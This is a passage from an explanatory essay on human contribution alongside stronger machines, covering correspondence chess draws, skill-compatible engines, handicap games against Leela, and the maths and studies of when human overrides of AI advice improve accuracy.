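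A high draw rate can almost completely hide a player's contribution. Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, writes that about 98% of games in many correspondence tournaments are now drawn. A player who won the other 2% would score just 51%. Under the Elo formula, that is a lead of about seven rating points, too small to notice in an event of 16 games per player. The run of draws in the 33rd final is not strong evidence that wins have become impossible, because 126 games in a row without a winner would happen about 8% of the time even if one game in 50 normally had one.

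The draws alone are poor evidence that human players never added anything to their engines, because the results don't show a benefit from faster hardware either. The same forum thread credited Tansel Turgut, a finalist in the 33rd championship, with a server that could run 256 threads of calculation at once. Turgut drew every game except the one against Dronov, as did the nine others who shared the title. Hardly anyone would conclude that a faster computer adds nothing to an engine's strength, and the draws could be hiding the person's contribution in the same way.

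That makes the second explanation of the tournament results more plausible, but it is not evidence that people do contribute. The evidence for that is mainly the testimony of players such as Edwards.

### Edwards's case for the skilled player

Edwards argues that winning the 32nd championship took more than having the best computers. He thinks engines are superb at tactics but poor at long-term planning when the pawns are locked. In such positions an engine may give a dozen moves the same rating, and he thinks it would be foolish to play the first one listed. A strong player instead studies every grandmaster game with the same pawn structure, works out where each piece belongs, and uses the engine to test the plan. Some people say they could draw with correspondence grandmasters by running Stockfish on a laptop, and Edwards challenges them to prove it.

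Edwards considers his game against Sergey Osipov of Russia his most important in the final. He wanted to force one of Black's pawns forward a step at a time until his own pieces could break through on the other side of the board. He ran his engines for five days or more on every move, but they didn't help him with the plan. Black's pawn did not take its second step until move 71. Forcing a third would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which is enough for a draw under the rules. Edwards switched to another plan, and the game ended in a draw on move 119.

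This is hard to interpret. Edwards thinks the engine rated the moves equally because it failed to detect a plan that a person could see. But an engine should also rate a dozen moves as equal if they all lead to a draw, and the game was drawn. Osipov's defence, which Edwards also considers largely human, may have been as good as the attack. Or it may not have mattered which sensible moves either player chose.

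In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards places his clearest successes, the wins over Lobanov and Cruzado Dueñas (his opponent in the rook ending), before neural-network engines, and says that everything has changed since. When he ran those engines over his earlier correspondence games, he found serious errors in almost all of them. He thinks slow manoeuvring in fixed structures may be people's main remaining hope. Even in the 2020 final, by his account, he let the computer find the draw in three games with Black.

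Edwards's remarks about Russia weaken the case further. He blames the Russian team's poor result in the correspondence Olympiad on a lack of high-performance computers, and cites it as proof that nobody can compete without computing power. If skilled players finish at the bottom of the table because their hardware is inferior, then hardware mattered more at that level than anything they could add. People may still contribute something when their machines are equal, but probably not much.

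### What would separate the explanations?

A fair test of whether people still improve on their engines would match centaurs (human-engine teams) against entries that always play an engine's first choice, with the same programs, hardware and thinking time. Games from the normal starting position would probably produce more draws and leave the question unanswered, so the games would have to begin from positions where a small improvement in play can change the result.

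The Top Chess Engine Championship, a contest between programs, avoids long runs of draws by starting games from unbalanced openings. Correspondence players have begun to try this too. In September 2025, the Welsh federation started a test event with openings selected by the engine championship's organisers. ICCF lists 42 games and two sections of seven players, all rated above 2500. One of the players, Harvey Williamson, wrote in the forum thread *ICCF tries to value draws* (Uski, 2025) that it was nice to be in a tournament where 99% of the games would not be draws.

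If that prediction is right, the openings may be too unbalanced for this purpose. When the side with the better position nearly always wins, the opening decides the game and the result still doesn't show the players' skill. The most informative positions are close to the border between a draw and a win, where perhaps half the games have a winner. Each pair of opponents should play both sides of a position.

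A small advantage is also hard to detect in a small number of games. If half the games are decisive, the standard error of an average score over 42 games is about 5.5 percentage points, so only an advantage of around 11 points or more would stand out clearly. Detecting an advantage of two points would take roughly 1,250 games. Correspondence chess is slow, so playing that many would require many players or several years.

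Another reform would score draws differently. Venceslav Rutar, a retired Slovenian physicist, proposes five points for a win. In a draw, the side with more material at the end would get three points and the other side one, or each would get two if material is equal. Nickel had argued for distinguishing between kinds of draw in *Correspondence Chess*, an open letter written when 80–90% of games were drawn. He helped to organise a trial of Rutar's system, which began in November 2025 with 13 strong players and 78 games, and he expected the first results to take months.

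Rutar's system would produce more varied scores, but it is less clear what they would measure. One reader objected that extra material is often not an advantage, and that players would stop sacrificing pieces for an attack. A player could also gain by adjusting an engine to aim for material at the end of the game. This would be a human contribution, but a programmer would only need to make it once, and every other player could then copy it.

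Neither trial includes engines playing alone, so even a clear winner might have won because of better hardware. If the trials included them, researchers could also measure how much computing power a human partner is worth, by giving the unaided engines more of it until they matched the centaurs (teams of a human and an engine). If a second server helped a team as much as years of chess study, few teams would choose the study.

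The ICCF could also get decisive games back by banning engines, but a separate rated division without them failed to win majority support in its rules committee, according to Doren (2025), in *Report of the Rules Director*. Such a division would test how people play without machines, which even the fairest centaur tournament doesn't do. Edwards prepared for machine failure by buying equipment. He runs two servers, partly in case one fails, and his advice to aspiring grandmasters includes getting a home generator and several backup power supplies.

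## Can a weaker player carry on from a stronger one's position?

If Edwards's backup power supplies failed too, he would have to finish his games alone, from positions his engines had helped to build. Even if those positions were evaluated as good, he might not be able to play them well. An engine may choose a move that wins only if it is followed up correctly on each of the next ten moves, and players who copy engine moves into their own games often can't do that.

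Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) turned this problem into a test in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*. They call a strong player skill-compatible if a much weaker one could take over at any point and still perform well.

### Engines that suit a weak partner

The researchers used two team games. In the tag-team game, each side has a strong engine and a weak one. A coin flip before every move decides which of them makes it, and they cannot consult each other. In hand-and-brain, the strong engine (the brain) names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak one (the hand) chooses a move with a piece of that type.

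The weak player was Maia 1100, a lower-rated version of the human-like network in Shoresh and Loewenstein's simulated centaurs. It learned from games by people rated around 1100 on the chess site Lichess, near the 20th percentile there. The standard strong player was a small version of Leela, which the researchers estimated at about 3050 Elo.

They then built three agents to replace Leela. The tree agent is Maia with a search added. It explores future positions using only Maia's predictions and evaluations, so it chooses moves as if everyone played like a weak human.

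The expector uses models of the other players. In the tag-team game, it evaluates its five most promising moves under each of the four possible outcomes of the next two coin flips, then picks the move with the best average chance of winning. In hand-and-brain, it considers how Maia would likely move each piece and names the piece whose moves are best on average. The attuned agent is Leela trained further on 10,000 games between teams of Leela and Maia.

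Each agent led a team against one led by Leela, with Maia 1100 as the weak partner on both sides. The table shows the agents' share of the points. The last column shows how they did against Leela alone, with the tag-team versions of the expector and the attuned agent.

| Strong player | Tag team | Hand-and-brain | Ordinary chess against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% |
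| Attuned | 55.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% |
| Maia 1100 | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

All three agents beat Leela's team in both games, although Leela beat each of them heavily in ordinary chess. The contrast was greatest for the tree agent, which scored almost nothing against Leela alone. Being weak was not enough to win, though, since Maia's team lost badly when Maia itself took the strong player's place.

Leela helped Maia surprisingly little by naming the piece to move. When Maia chose all its own moves, it still scored 40% against a Maia with Leela's help, a difference of only about 70 points under the Elo formula.

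### Helping a partner and trapping an opponent

To find out how the agents won, Hamade and colleagues measured how much each move reduced a side's chance of winning, as judged by Leela. In the tag-team games between the expector and Leela, the expector lost an average of 1.37 percentage points per move and Leela lost 1.16. But the expector's weaker partner, Maia, lost only 3.37 points per move, while Leela's Maia partner lost 4.21. The expector played slightly worse moves than Leela, and in return its partner played much better than Leela's.

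The expector can produce this difference by putting its partner in positions where the natural move is good, or by putting the opposing Maia in positions where the natural move is a mistake. The researchers built one version that only helped its partner, which scored 57.0%, and another that only set traps, which scored 62.5%. They suspect that trapping is easier because a trap can work on the next move, whereas help must still be useful after the opponent replies.

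The helper's 57% is the more relevant result for human takeover. A person who replaces a failed machine benefits if the machine has left a manageable situation, but usually has no weak opponent who might fall into a trap. In hand-and-brain, the tree agent's guidance made its own partner's moves slightly worse, but its team won because it provoked more errors by the opponents.

The difference between the two Maias was largest in positions close to winning, where a weak player has the most to lose. So a weaker player who takes over with a big advantage still depends on how the machine gained it.

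### What the team games leave out

In the tag-team game, the strong player soon comes back. Once Maia gets the move, it makes two in a row on average before a coin flip returns the move to its partner, and there is only a one in 16 chance that it makes five or more. This is more like a series of short interruptions than a takeover after a failure. The experiment's closest match to losing the machine permanently is the team in which Maia made every move, which scored 7.5% against a team in which Leela made half the moves.

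The agents also had to suit a particular partner. When Hamade and colleagues paired the agents built for Maia 1100 with the stronger Maia 1900, three of the six fell below 50%. All six built for Maia 1900 stayed above 50% with the weaker Maia. The researchers' explanation is that agents built for a very weak player take more risks to exploit its mistakes, and the stronger Maia makes fewer. If this holds elsewhere, designers who are unsure who will take over should avoid tuning a machine to one very weak successor.

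Style matters as well as strength. When both teams included a weakened Stockfish about as strong as Maia 1100, the expector and the attuned agent built for Maia each scored only 44%. The expector did better with models of 23 individual Lichess players, approximating each with the generic Maia nearest in rating. Its median score was 53.3%, and it was clearly ahead with 18 of the 23.

Those players were still models rather than people. CSSLab (2020), the University of Toronto group behind Maia, reported that its versions predicted between 46% and just over 52% of the moves people made. That was much better than ordinary engines, but it leaves about half of human moves unexplained. Maia also doesn't model the panic a person may feel when a strong partner suddenly disappears.

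For *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025), Nargund, Caetano and colleagues had 21 members of a chess club each play one full game of hand-and-brain with Maia 1500 as their partner, choosing before every move whether to be the hand or the brain. When players had just switched roles, the team's next move lost an average of 0.79 pawns by Stockfish's evaluation, compared with 0.60 when they had kept the same role.

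Switching may not have caused the worse moves, because players may have switched when they were already confused. But the interviews suggest that it could have, because players couldn't ask their partner about its plan and had to guess. One wondered, "why does it want me to move that piece?" A few suspected that Maia was making bad moves on purpose. Their partner was an intermediate player, so the study doesn't show how people would cope with a superhuman partner's plans.

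Better information can help a successor only up to a point. *Handoff Debt* (2026) studies AI coding agents that take over half-finished programming tasks. It keeps the code and the successor the same and varies what the successor receives about the earlier work. It notes that a strong successor may reconstruct what happened without a record, while a weaker one may fail even with a good handoff. A chess player who takes over a game can see the whole board, and the difficulty is knowing what to play.

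### A rook ahead and still losing

Handicap games in chess test this with people. At rook odds, the stronger side starts without one of its rooks. The weaker player therefore starts with a winning position, as if they had taken over from an engine, and has to win it without a partner's help.

On 29 November 2025, 17 players in Jerusalem played the chess engine Leela, which started each game without one of its rooks. The players were rated from 1900 to 2463 and were offered cash prizes for wins and draws. They each had 90 minutes per game plus 30 seconds per move, while Leela took only minutes per game and played up to 12 games at once. The players won 5 games, drew 8 and lost 18, according to *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, a report by Leela Chess Zero, the project that develops the engine.

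The players scored 29% of the points. Their average rating was 2166, and Leela performed like someone rated 2321. Even Hamade's small version of Leela was rated about 3050, so the handicap must have lowered Leela's performance by at least 700 rating points, but it was still the stronger side.

Every winner had an accuracy of at least 97%, as measured by Lichess using Stockfish. Some players drew with up to 94%, and some lost with 90–92%. The 97% figure partly reflects the result itself, because Lichess bases accuracy on how much each move reduces a player's chance of winning. Someone who stays far ahead gets a high score even with some imprecise moves. There were also only five wins, so the figure is weak evidence that winning requires near-perfect play. The losses are more informative because they show that a player with an extra rook could make mostly good moves and still lose.

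Much stronger players have struggled at faster speeds. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, played 16 blitz games against Leela at knight odds in May 2025. *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that he won the first, drew two and lost 13. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps to run Leela's handicap programs, adds that other players in the world's top 50 had scored 4% in 80 such games. Nakamura said of his games, "It's like I think I'm okay and then I'm not okay at all" (quoted in Chessdom's *Hikaru Nakamura vs Leela*).

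Later that year, Nakamura tried rook odds and lost 9.5–4.5, although he also had the first move in eight of the 14 games. Kaufman (2025) writes in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura had expected the larger handicap to make more of a difference.

In March 2026, Leela played without its queen against opponents who played without one knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first strong titled player with a winning score over 30 consecutive games. With three minutes per player and no extra time, Leela scored more than 86% in the first 300 games. The organisers then allowed an extra second per move, and titled players played over 400 games at that speed before Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster rated above 2700 in blitz, won the prize.

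| Player | Leela's handicap | Time per player | Games | Player's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 players in Jerusalem | Rook | 90 min + 30 s per move | 31 | 29% |
| Top-50 grandmasters, since February 2025 | Rook | Mostly 3 min + 2 s | 59 | 25% |
| Nakamura | Rook | 3 min + 2 s | 14 | 32% |
| Nakamura | Knight | 3 min + 2 s | 16 | 12.5% |
| Xiong | Queen for knight | 3 min + 1 s | 34 | 59% |
| Felix Xie, the runner-up | Queen for knight | 3 min + 1 s | 57 | 44% |

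Thinking time made a large difference. The Jerusalem players did slightly better than the top-50 grandmasters, despite being rated more than 500 points lower on average, because they had far longer to think. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that the difference between the two speeds is worth about 600 rating points. Even one extra second per move helped in the queen-for-knight games, because a win over Leela took more than 70 moves on average, which added over a minute to a three-minute game.

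With enough time, a grandmaster can hold on to a smaller advantage. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, a forum thread, reports that Benjamin won two games with an extra knight, lost one and drew the rest. Leela was losing the endgame in the last of those draws.

### How the advantage disappears

The handicap versions of Leela are good at making people lose winning positions. Chess engines normally choose moves as if the opponent will find the best reply. This works poorly for an engine that starts a queen down, because every move loses against the best replies, so the search doesn't favor positions that are difficult for the opponent over easy ones.

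*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) measured this problem in games at queen odds against a fixed opponent. Leela's usual search won 23% of the games when it examined 100 positions per move and 35% at 800, but only 25% at 20,000, because the deeper search found the replies that defeated its own traps.

Joshi's alternative stops refining its prediction of the opponent's reply after a set number of looks, so the imagined opponent can still make mistakes while the search goes deeper on Leela's own moves. This change raised the win rate to 37%, 58% and 82% at the same three settings and added about 150 Elo points against people online.

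Leela also avoids even exchanges of pieces. Kaufman explains that it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4, because the same deficit is proportionally smaller when more pieces remain. A crowded board also gives a person more chances to overlook something. In Jerusalem, Leela won through long tactical complications, while the five human winners simplified into winning endings.

An amateur describes the same approach in the discussion of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of online handicap games. Leela started without its bishops and knights, and the amateur, who had played perhaps 15 normal games of chess, traded pieces and won after several attempts. Once Leela had little left beyond a rook, it had so few possible moves that the amateur could check each one for danger, and the gap in skill hardly mattered.

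In the queen-for-knight challenge, drawing was easier than winning. Players found that Leela would usually accept a draw by repetition when it was far behind. A draw lets a person stop the game at an acceptable result, which demands much less than converting the advantage into a win.

### Is Leela too harsh a test?

A person who takes over usually doesn't face an opponent looking for their mistakes. Bad weather or a worn pump can be dangerous, but neither adapts to what the person is likely to misjudge. The results against Leela therefore probably overstate how large an advantage a successor needs in such cases.

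Results from an older engine suggest that the exaggeration could be large. According to Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024), Komodo Dragon started a knight down in three matches against grandmasters, winning 3 games, drawing 8 and losing 10, so the grandmasters scored 67%. With the same handicap and at a similar rapid speed, the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman scored only 17% against the specially trained Leela, losing 14 of 18 games. The comparison is rough because the opponents and hardware differed.

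The online results may also make people look worse than they are. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that players who start winning move on to a smaller handicap or stop playing, while those who keep losing carry on. People may also copy Leela's fast pace and play worse than usual. Neither problem should have affected the Jerusalem event much, since it had a fixed schedule and prize money.

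In other ways, handicap games are easier than a real takeover. The players know exactly what their advantage is, start from the most familiar position in chess, and play every move on their own side. Someone who replaces an engine on move 30 may inherit an advantage they can't identify, in a type of position they would never have chosen. Bainbridge's manual operators came in early to get a feel for the process, but a blitz player has no time for that.

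### How much margin does a successor need?

A person can take over successfully if the margin they inherit is larger than what they will lose through their own mistakes before reaching safety. If *L* is the margin, *e* the successor's average loss per move and *n* the number of moves until the position is easy, the successor needs roughly

*L* > *n* × *e*.

Weaker players also need a margin for error, because their mistakes vary widely in size. In Nargund's games, the standard deviation of the loss per move was larger than the average loss, so one bad move could do as much damage as many ordinary ones.

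In the queen-for-knight games, the player starts six pawns ahead by the usual piece values. For that lead to last 70 moves, the player must lose less than 0.09 pawns per move on average. The club players in Nargund's study and their engine partner lost about 0.6 pawns per move even when the player had not switched roles. At that rate, they would lose the six-pawn lead in about ten moves against an opponent that gave nothing back.

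More thinking time reduces *e*, and exchanging pieces can reduce both *e* and *n*. The machine can also help by keeping a larger margin or by avoiding positions where its successor is likely to make mistakes, but this weakens its play. The expector scored 14% against Leela in ordinary chess, a deficit of about 315 rating points. Part of that deficit may come from the expector's shallower search, so the figure may overstate the strength lost to compatibility.

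An attuned agent may not need to give up as much playing strength as the standard version does. Hamade and colleagues trained a variant on Leela's moves from the team games but not Maia's. It scored 36.5% against Leela in ordinary chess, about three times as much as the standard version, but its share in the tag-team game was 52%, compared with the standard version's 55%. Machines that keep most of their strength may therefore give less help to the weaker players who take over from them.

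The machine's evaluation is a poor guide to whether a person can take over, because it is based on the machine continuing to play. Shoresh and Loewenstein found this "curse of knowledge" when Stockfish managed a weaker team. A better estimate would come from playing the position out many times with a model of the person taking over, much as control engineers define a recoverable region by what a particular backup can handle. If that model usually loses a position the machine rates as winning, the machine needs to hand over earlier or steer towards a simpler position while it is still working.

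## Does human correction help when the machine is more accurate?

Overriding some of a machine's decisions is less demanding for a person than continuing the task without it. Overrides can improve the results even if the person is worse at the task overall, as long as they are right in some of the cases where the machine is wrong and can tell which cases those are.

Suppose a machine answers yes-or-no questions correctly 95% of the time, and the person who reviews its answers would, working alone, be right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the machine and the reviewer agree in 77% of cases, and are nearly always correct when they do. In another 19% only the machine is right, and in the remaining 4% only the reviewer is.

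A reviewer who always insisted on their own answer would cut accuracy from 95% to 80%. To improve on the machine, they have to choose when to intervene. In every 100 cases, they could spoil 19 correct answers and fix four wrong ones, so they must be more than 4.75 times as likely to override the machine when their own answer is right as when it is wrong. If the machine is right 99% of the time, they must be about 25 times as likely.

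### The general formula

Let *m* be the machine's accuracy and *r* the reviewer's. When the two disagree, let *a* be the chance that the reviewer overrides the machine if the reviewer is right, and *b* the chance if the machine is right. With independent errors,

accuracy with the reviewer = *m* + *a* *r*(1 − *m*) − *b* *m*(1 − *r*).

Overriding therefore helps only if

*a* / *b* > [*m* / (1 − *m*)] / [*r* / (1 − *r*)].

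The right-hand side is the machine's odds of being right divided by the reviewer's odds, which are 19 to 1 and 4 to 1 in the first example. The table holds the reviewer's accuracy at 80% and raises the machine's. Its last column is for a fairly selective reviewer, who overrides the machine in 80% of the cases where only the reviewer is right and in 10% of the cases where only the machine is right.

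| Machine's accuracy | Only the reviewer is right | Only the machine is right | Ratio needed | Accuracy with the selective reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8% | 18% | 2.25 | 94.6% |
| 95% | 4% | 19% | 4.75 | 96.3% |
| 99% | 0.8% | 19.8% | 24.75 | 97.7% |
| 99.9% | 0.08% | 19.98% | about 250 | 98.0% |

The reviewer is equally good in every row, but makes results more accurate with the first two machines and less accurate with the other two. Better machines also leave less room for improvement. Perfectly chosen overrides would add 4 percentage points to the accuracy of a machine that is right 95% of the time, but only 0.8 points if the machine is right 99% of the time.

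Lost practice makes the reviewer's job harder. If relying on the machine lowers the reviewer's accuracy from 80% to 70%, the ratio needed for the 95%-accurate machine rises from 4.75 to about 8.

Assuming independence favors the reviewer, because people and machines often find the same cases hard. If the reviewer alone were right in 2% of cases instead of 4%, the machine alone would be right in 17%, and the required ratio would be 8.5. Even a reviewer who knew the answer in every case the machine got wrong would need a ratio of 4. Out of every 100 cases, they could fix the machine's five errors, but all 20 of their own errors would be in cases the machine got right.

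The formula also weights all errors equally. If missing a tumour does far more harm than ordering an unnecessary scan, a physician can be much less selective about overriding a machine's finding that a patient is healthy. This is a reason to let people override more freely when wrongly accepting the machine's answer would do more harm than wrongly rejecting it.

### How well people choose when to override

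Most people are not nearly selective enough about when they override AI. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets containing more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfake videos. When the AI's advice contradicted their own answer, people kept their answer in 80% of cases where the AI was wrong and in 66% of cases where it was right, so they were only 1.2 times as likely to override the AI when it was wrong as when it was right.

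The AI in these datasets was right 77% of the time, so the required ratio was low. The AI disagreed with people and was right in 21% of all cases, and disagreed and was wrong in 13%, so the ratio needed was about 1.6. Based on these averages, people with advice would have been roughly 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the AI alone. If they treated the 95% accurate machine the same way, the final decisions would be about 86% accurate, although people might defer more to a machine they knew to be that good.

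In four of the datasets, some people also saw explanations of the AI's answers. The explanations did not consistently make them better at telling good advice from bad.

People can also defer too much to machines. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial in Lahore by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, who planted errors in AI advice. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered evaluating its answers. Each then worked through six written cases. Half could consult accurate advice throughout and scored 84.9% on average for diagnostic reasoning. The others had flawed advice in three cases and averaged 73.3%. If the flawed advice affected only those three cases, it lowered scores on them by about 23 points.

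One case involved a woman whose blood test pointed to myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. The AI suggested ALS, which is usually fatal, and cited an electrical test of her muscles that the physicians had never received. A physician could notice the missing test without being a better diagnostician than the AI. Since everyone took the course, the trial can't show whether physicians without it would have done worse.

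A 2023 study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues found a similar effect in 457 US clinicians. Their accuracy in cases of acute respiratory failure fell 11.3 percentage points below their unaided level when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model. Highlighting the parts of the X-ray that the model had used did little to help.

So the people in Berger's datasets trusted the AI too little on average, while Qazi's physicians trusted it too much. General advice to trust AI more or less might not fix either problem. Someone who overrides half as often in every kind of disagreement has the same ratio as before. If that ratio is too low, overriding less reduces the damage, but they can only match the machine by never overriding it.

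A program could instead decide when to ask a person. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tried this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), using GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, and more than 420 members of the public. The questions covered expert knowledge, fact-checking, long documents and detecting deception. The model was right on 68.9% of the 952 test questions, while a majority vote of people was right on 49.9%.

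The researchers used the person's answer when the model was unsure of its own, in some versions only if the person was confident. The best version was right 69.3% of the time, 0.4 points more than the model alone, which is too small a gain for the study to distinguish from chance. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of questions, so choosing perfectly between their answers would have raised accuracy to almost 78%. But the model's confidence was a poor guide to which questions these were, and on the deception tasks it was unrelated to whether the model was right.

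Xu and colleagues also tried showing people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, for questions where the model was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. Most of the gain came from adopting correct suggestions. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong, so the assistance didn't clearly make people better at correcting the model. Experts might do better, since the participants had no special training in the subjects.

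### Do teams beat the machine alone?

The best-known summary of earlier research, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, pooled 106 experiments. On average, people and AI working together did 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than the better of the two did alone. Working together improved results when people were better than the AI and worsened them when the AI was better (Medical Economics, *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?*, 2026).

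Most of the AI systems in those experiments are now obsolete, but the results match what the override formula predicts, and newer medical studies mostly do too. According to Medical Economics, a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of clinicians and AI did not outperform AI alone. This doesn't show that clinicians made the results worse, since the teams may have just matched the AI.

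Some trials of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, ended in a near tie between physicians using the model and the model alone. Goh and colleagues (2025) gave 92 physicians five cases on managing patient care. Physicians alone scored 35.7%, physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0%, and GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%. But the gap was larger in a trial by McDuff and colleagues (2025), in which 20 physicians listed possible diagnoses for difficult published cases. Their first ten included the correct diagnosis 44.4% of the time without AI and 51.7% with a specialised Google model. The model's own first ten included it 59.1% of the time.

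Access to AI raised physicians' scores by 7.3 points in both trials, which closed almost all of their gap with the model in the first but only half of it in the second. The remaining gap was larger in a study cited by epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), where GPT-4 alone had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 92% and physicians using it had 76%. AI can therefore help physicians greatly even when they don't improve on its results.

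*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) reports a similar result in business forecasting. Language models and people ranked 30 technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter by how much money they would raise, before anyone knew the outcome. The researchers scored each ranking by its correlation with the actual order, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relationship. The best of three trained investors scored 0.45, and the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.74. A combination of the two scored 0.67, less than the model alone.

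Csaszar and colleagues warn of an "augmentation trap", in which adding human judgement to a much better model only adds noise. They used simple rules to combine the human and model rankings afterwards, so the study doesn't show what an investor could achieve by discussing projects with a model. Human forecasts can also be better at identifying the most successful projects than their overall accuracy suggests. The pooled ranking of 346 managers scored only 0.19 for overall accuracy, but its top five projects raised 85% as much as the five most successful ones, compared with 50% for the best investor's top five.

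Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center consult many models, which have included AI models since June 2025. Yet Michael Lowry (2026) reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that, through 6 September of the 2026 season, Google DeepMind's model predicted storms' paths better than the center's official forecasts did, by up to 30% for forecasts five days ahead. The two predicted storms' strength about equally well.

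So the official forecasts of storms' paths would have been more accurate if the forecasters had copied that model. But they had to decide how much to trust it before the storms arrived, without knowing which model would do best. Similarly, the comparison in the Kickstarter study is with the best of about 20 models, and an investor choosing one in advance might have picked a weaker one.

### Counting the same evidence twice

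A person who combines their judgement with a machine's needs to know how much of the machine's information is new to them. Suppose a physician and an AI both suspect a disease because of the same blood test. Their agreement is weak confirmation, but the physician may treat it as two independent opinions.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models this mistake mathematically. A person and an AI both estimate an unknown quantity, and each sees some of the available evidence. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. The person knows how reliable each source is but wrongly assumes that the two of them share no evidence, an error economists call correlation neglect.

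Let τ₀ be the amount of information everyone starts with, τ_H the amount in the person's evidence and τ_A the amount in the AI's. Technically, each is a precision, which is one divided by a variance. The average squared errors are

person alone: 1 / (τ₀ + τ_H)

AI alone: 1 / (τ₀ + τ_A)

person with AI: 1 / *T* + 2λτ_A / *T*², where *T* = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A.

The first part of the last formula is the error if the two sources were independent. The second part is the error added by their overlap, both because the shared information was not new and because it was counted twice.

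In the table, τ₀ and τ_H both equal 1, and 45% of the AI's evidence overlaps with the person's. The last column is for a person who accounts perfectly for the overlap.

| AI's information relative to the person's | Person alone | AI alone | Person who double-counts | Person who combines perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 times | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.472 | 0.461 |
| Equal | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.433 | 0.420 |
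| 1.5 times | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.396 | 0.377 |
| 2 times | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.363 | 0.331 |

The person counts some evidence twice by giving extra weight to evidence already included in the AI's answer. Even so, the person and the AI do better together than either does alone until the AI has about 1.55 times as much information as the person. By then, the AI's evidence includes about 70% of the person's, and the AI does better alone.

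As overlap increases, the range in which the person and the AI do better together narrows. At 67% overlap, the AI's advice makes the person do worse until the AI has 0.68 times the person's information, and the AI does better alone once it has 1.10 times as much. Above 75% overlap, the two never do better together, so the best choice is whichever has more information.

This is why Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually becomes the better choice if AI keeps improving and people don't learn to use it better. In their model, a person who combined the evidence perfectly would never make the AI worse, but wouldn't improve it much either. In the last row of the table, the person reduces the error only from 0.333 to 0.331, because the AI already has 90% of the person's evidence.

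The conclusion also assumes that the AI can keep finding new evidence. Suppose it can read a patient's records but cannot examine the patient, and the records contain only 1.25 times as much information as the physician has. At 45% overlap, the AI then never reaches the point where it does better alone. How long people stay useful depends on how much they know that the AI cannot learn. New sensors or a longer conversation with the patient could change that amount.

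Evidence the AI lacks can be very valuable. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A physician and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. When one flags a patient, the chance that the patient has the disease is still only 6.5%. If both flag the patient and their evidence is independent, the chance rises to 83.1%. The researchers therefore suggest training AI to predict what people miss, or designing interfaces that separate new information from what the person already knows.

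### Asking people before they see the answer

People can avoid some of these problems by judging a case before they see the AI's answer. Berger and colleagues propose a simple version in which a person and an AI decide independently. If they agree, their answer is final. If not, a second person who has seen neither answer breaks the tie.

The researchers used judgements from the same ten datasets to calculate how every possible pair of people would have performed. In every dataset, tiebreaking was more accurate than giving people AI advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall. When the AI was right, tiebreakers sided with it 71% of the time, while people who received the same correct advice adopted it only 34% of the time.

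The method needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. Organisations could reduce the staff costs by having junior staff judge every case and experts break the ties. The least accurate third of participants gained 17 points over AI advice when their tiebreaker came from the most accurate third. Judging cases unaided also gives people regular practice, which Bainbridge thought operators needed to be able to take over.

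It is easier to improve on how people typically use AI advice than to outperform the AI itself. In the first example, where the machine is 95% accurate and people are 80% accurate, independent tiebreaking is 94.4% accurate. That is far better than the 86% for typical advice-taking but slightly worse than the machine alone. With a machine that is 99% accurate, tiebreaking reaches 95.7%, which is 3.3 percentage points below the machine alone.

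If two people independently reach the same answer, each with odds of 4 to 1 of being right, their combined odds are 16 to 1. They can justifiably outvote a machine with lower odds than that, meaning an accuracy below about 94%. Three such people have combined odds of 64 to 1, which is still too low to justify outvoting a machine that is right 99% of the time. Outvoting that machine would take four people who all disagreed with it.

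Real people need even larger majorities, because their errors are not independent. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the tiebreaker in Berger's data sided with the first person only 47% of the time. Tiebreakers were about 1.6 times as likely to overrule the AI when it was wrong as when it was right, which is almost exactly the ratio needed in these datasets to match the AI's accuracy. On average, tiebreaking removed the harm people did by resisting good advice, but it improved little, if at all, on the AI alone.

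### Should physicians check a more accurate AI?

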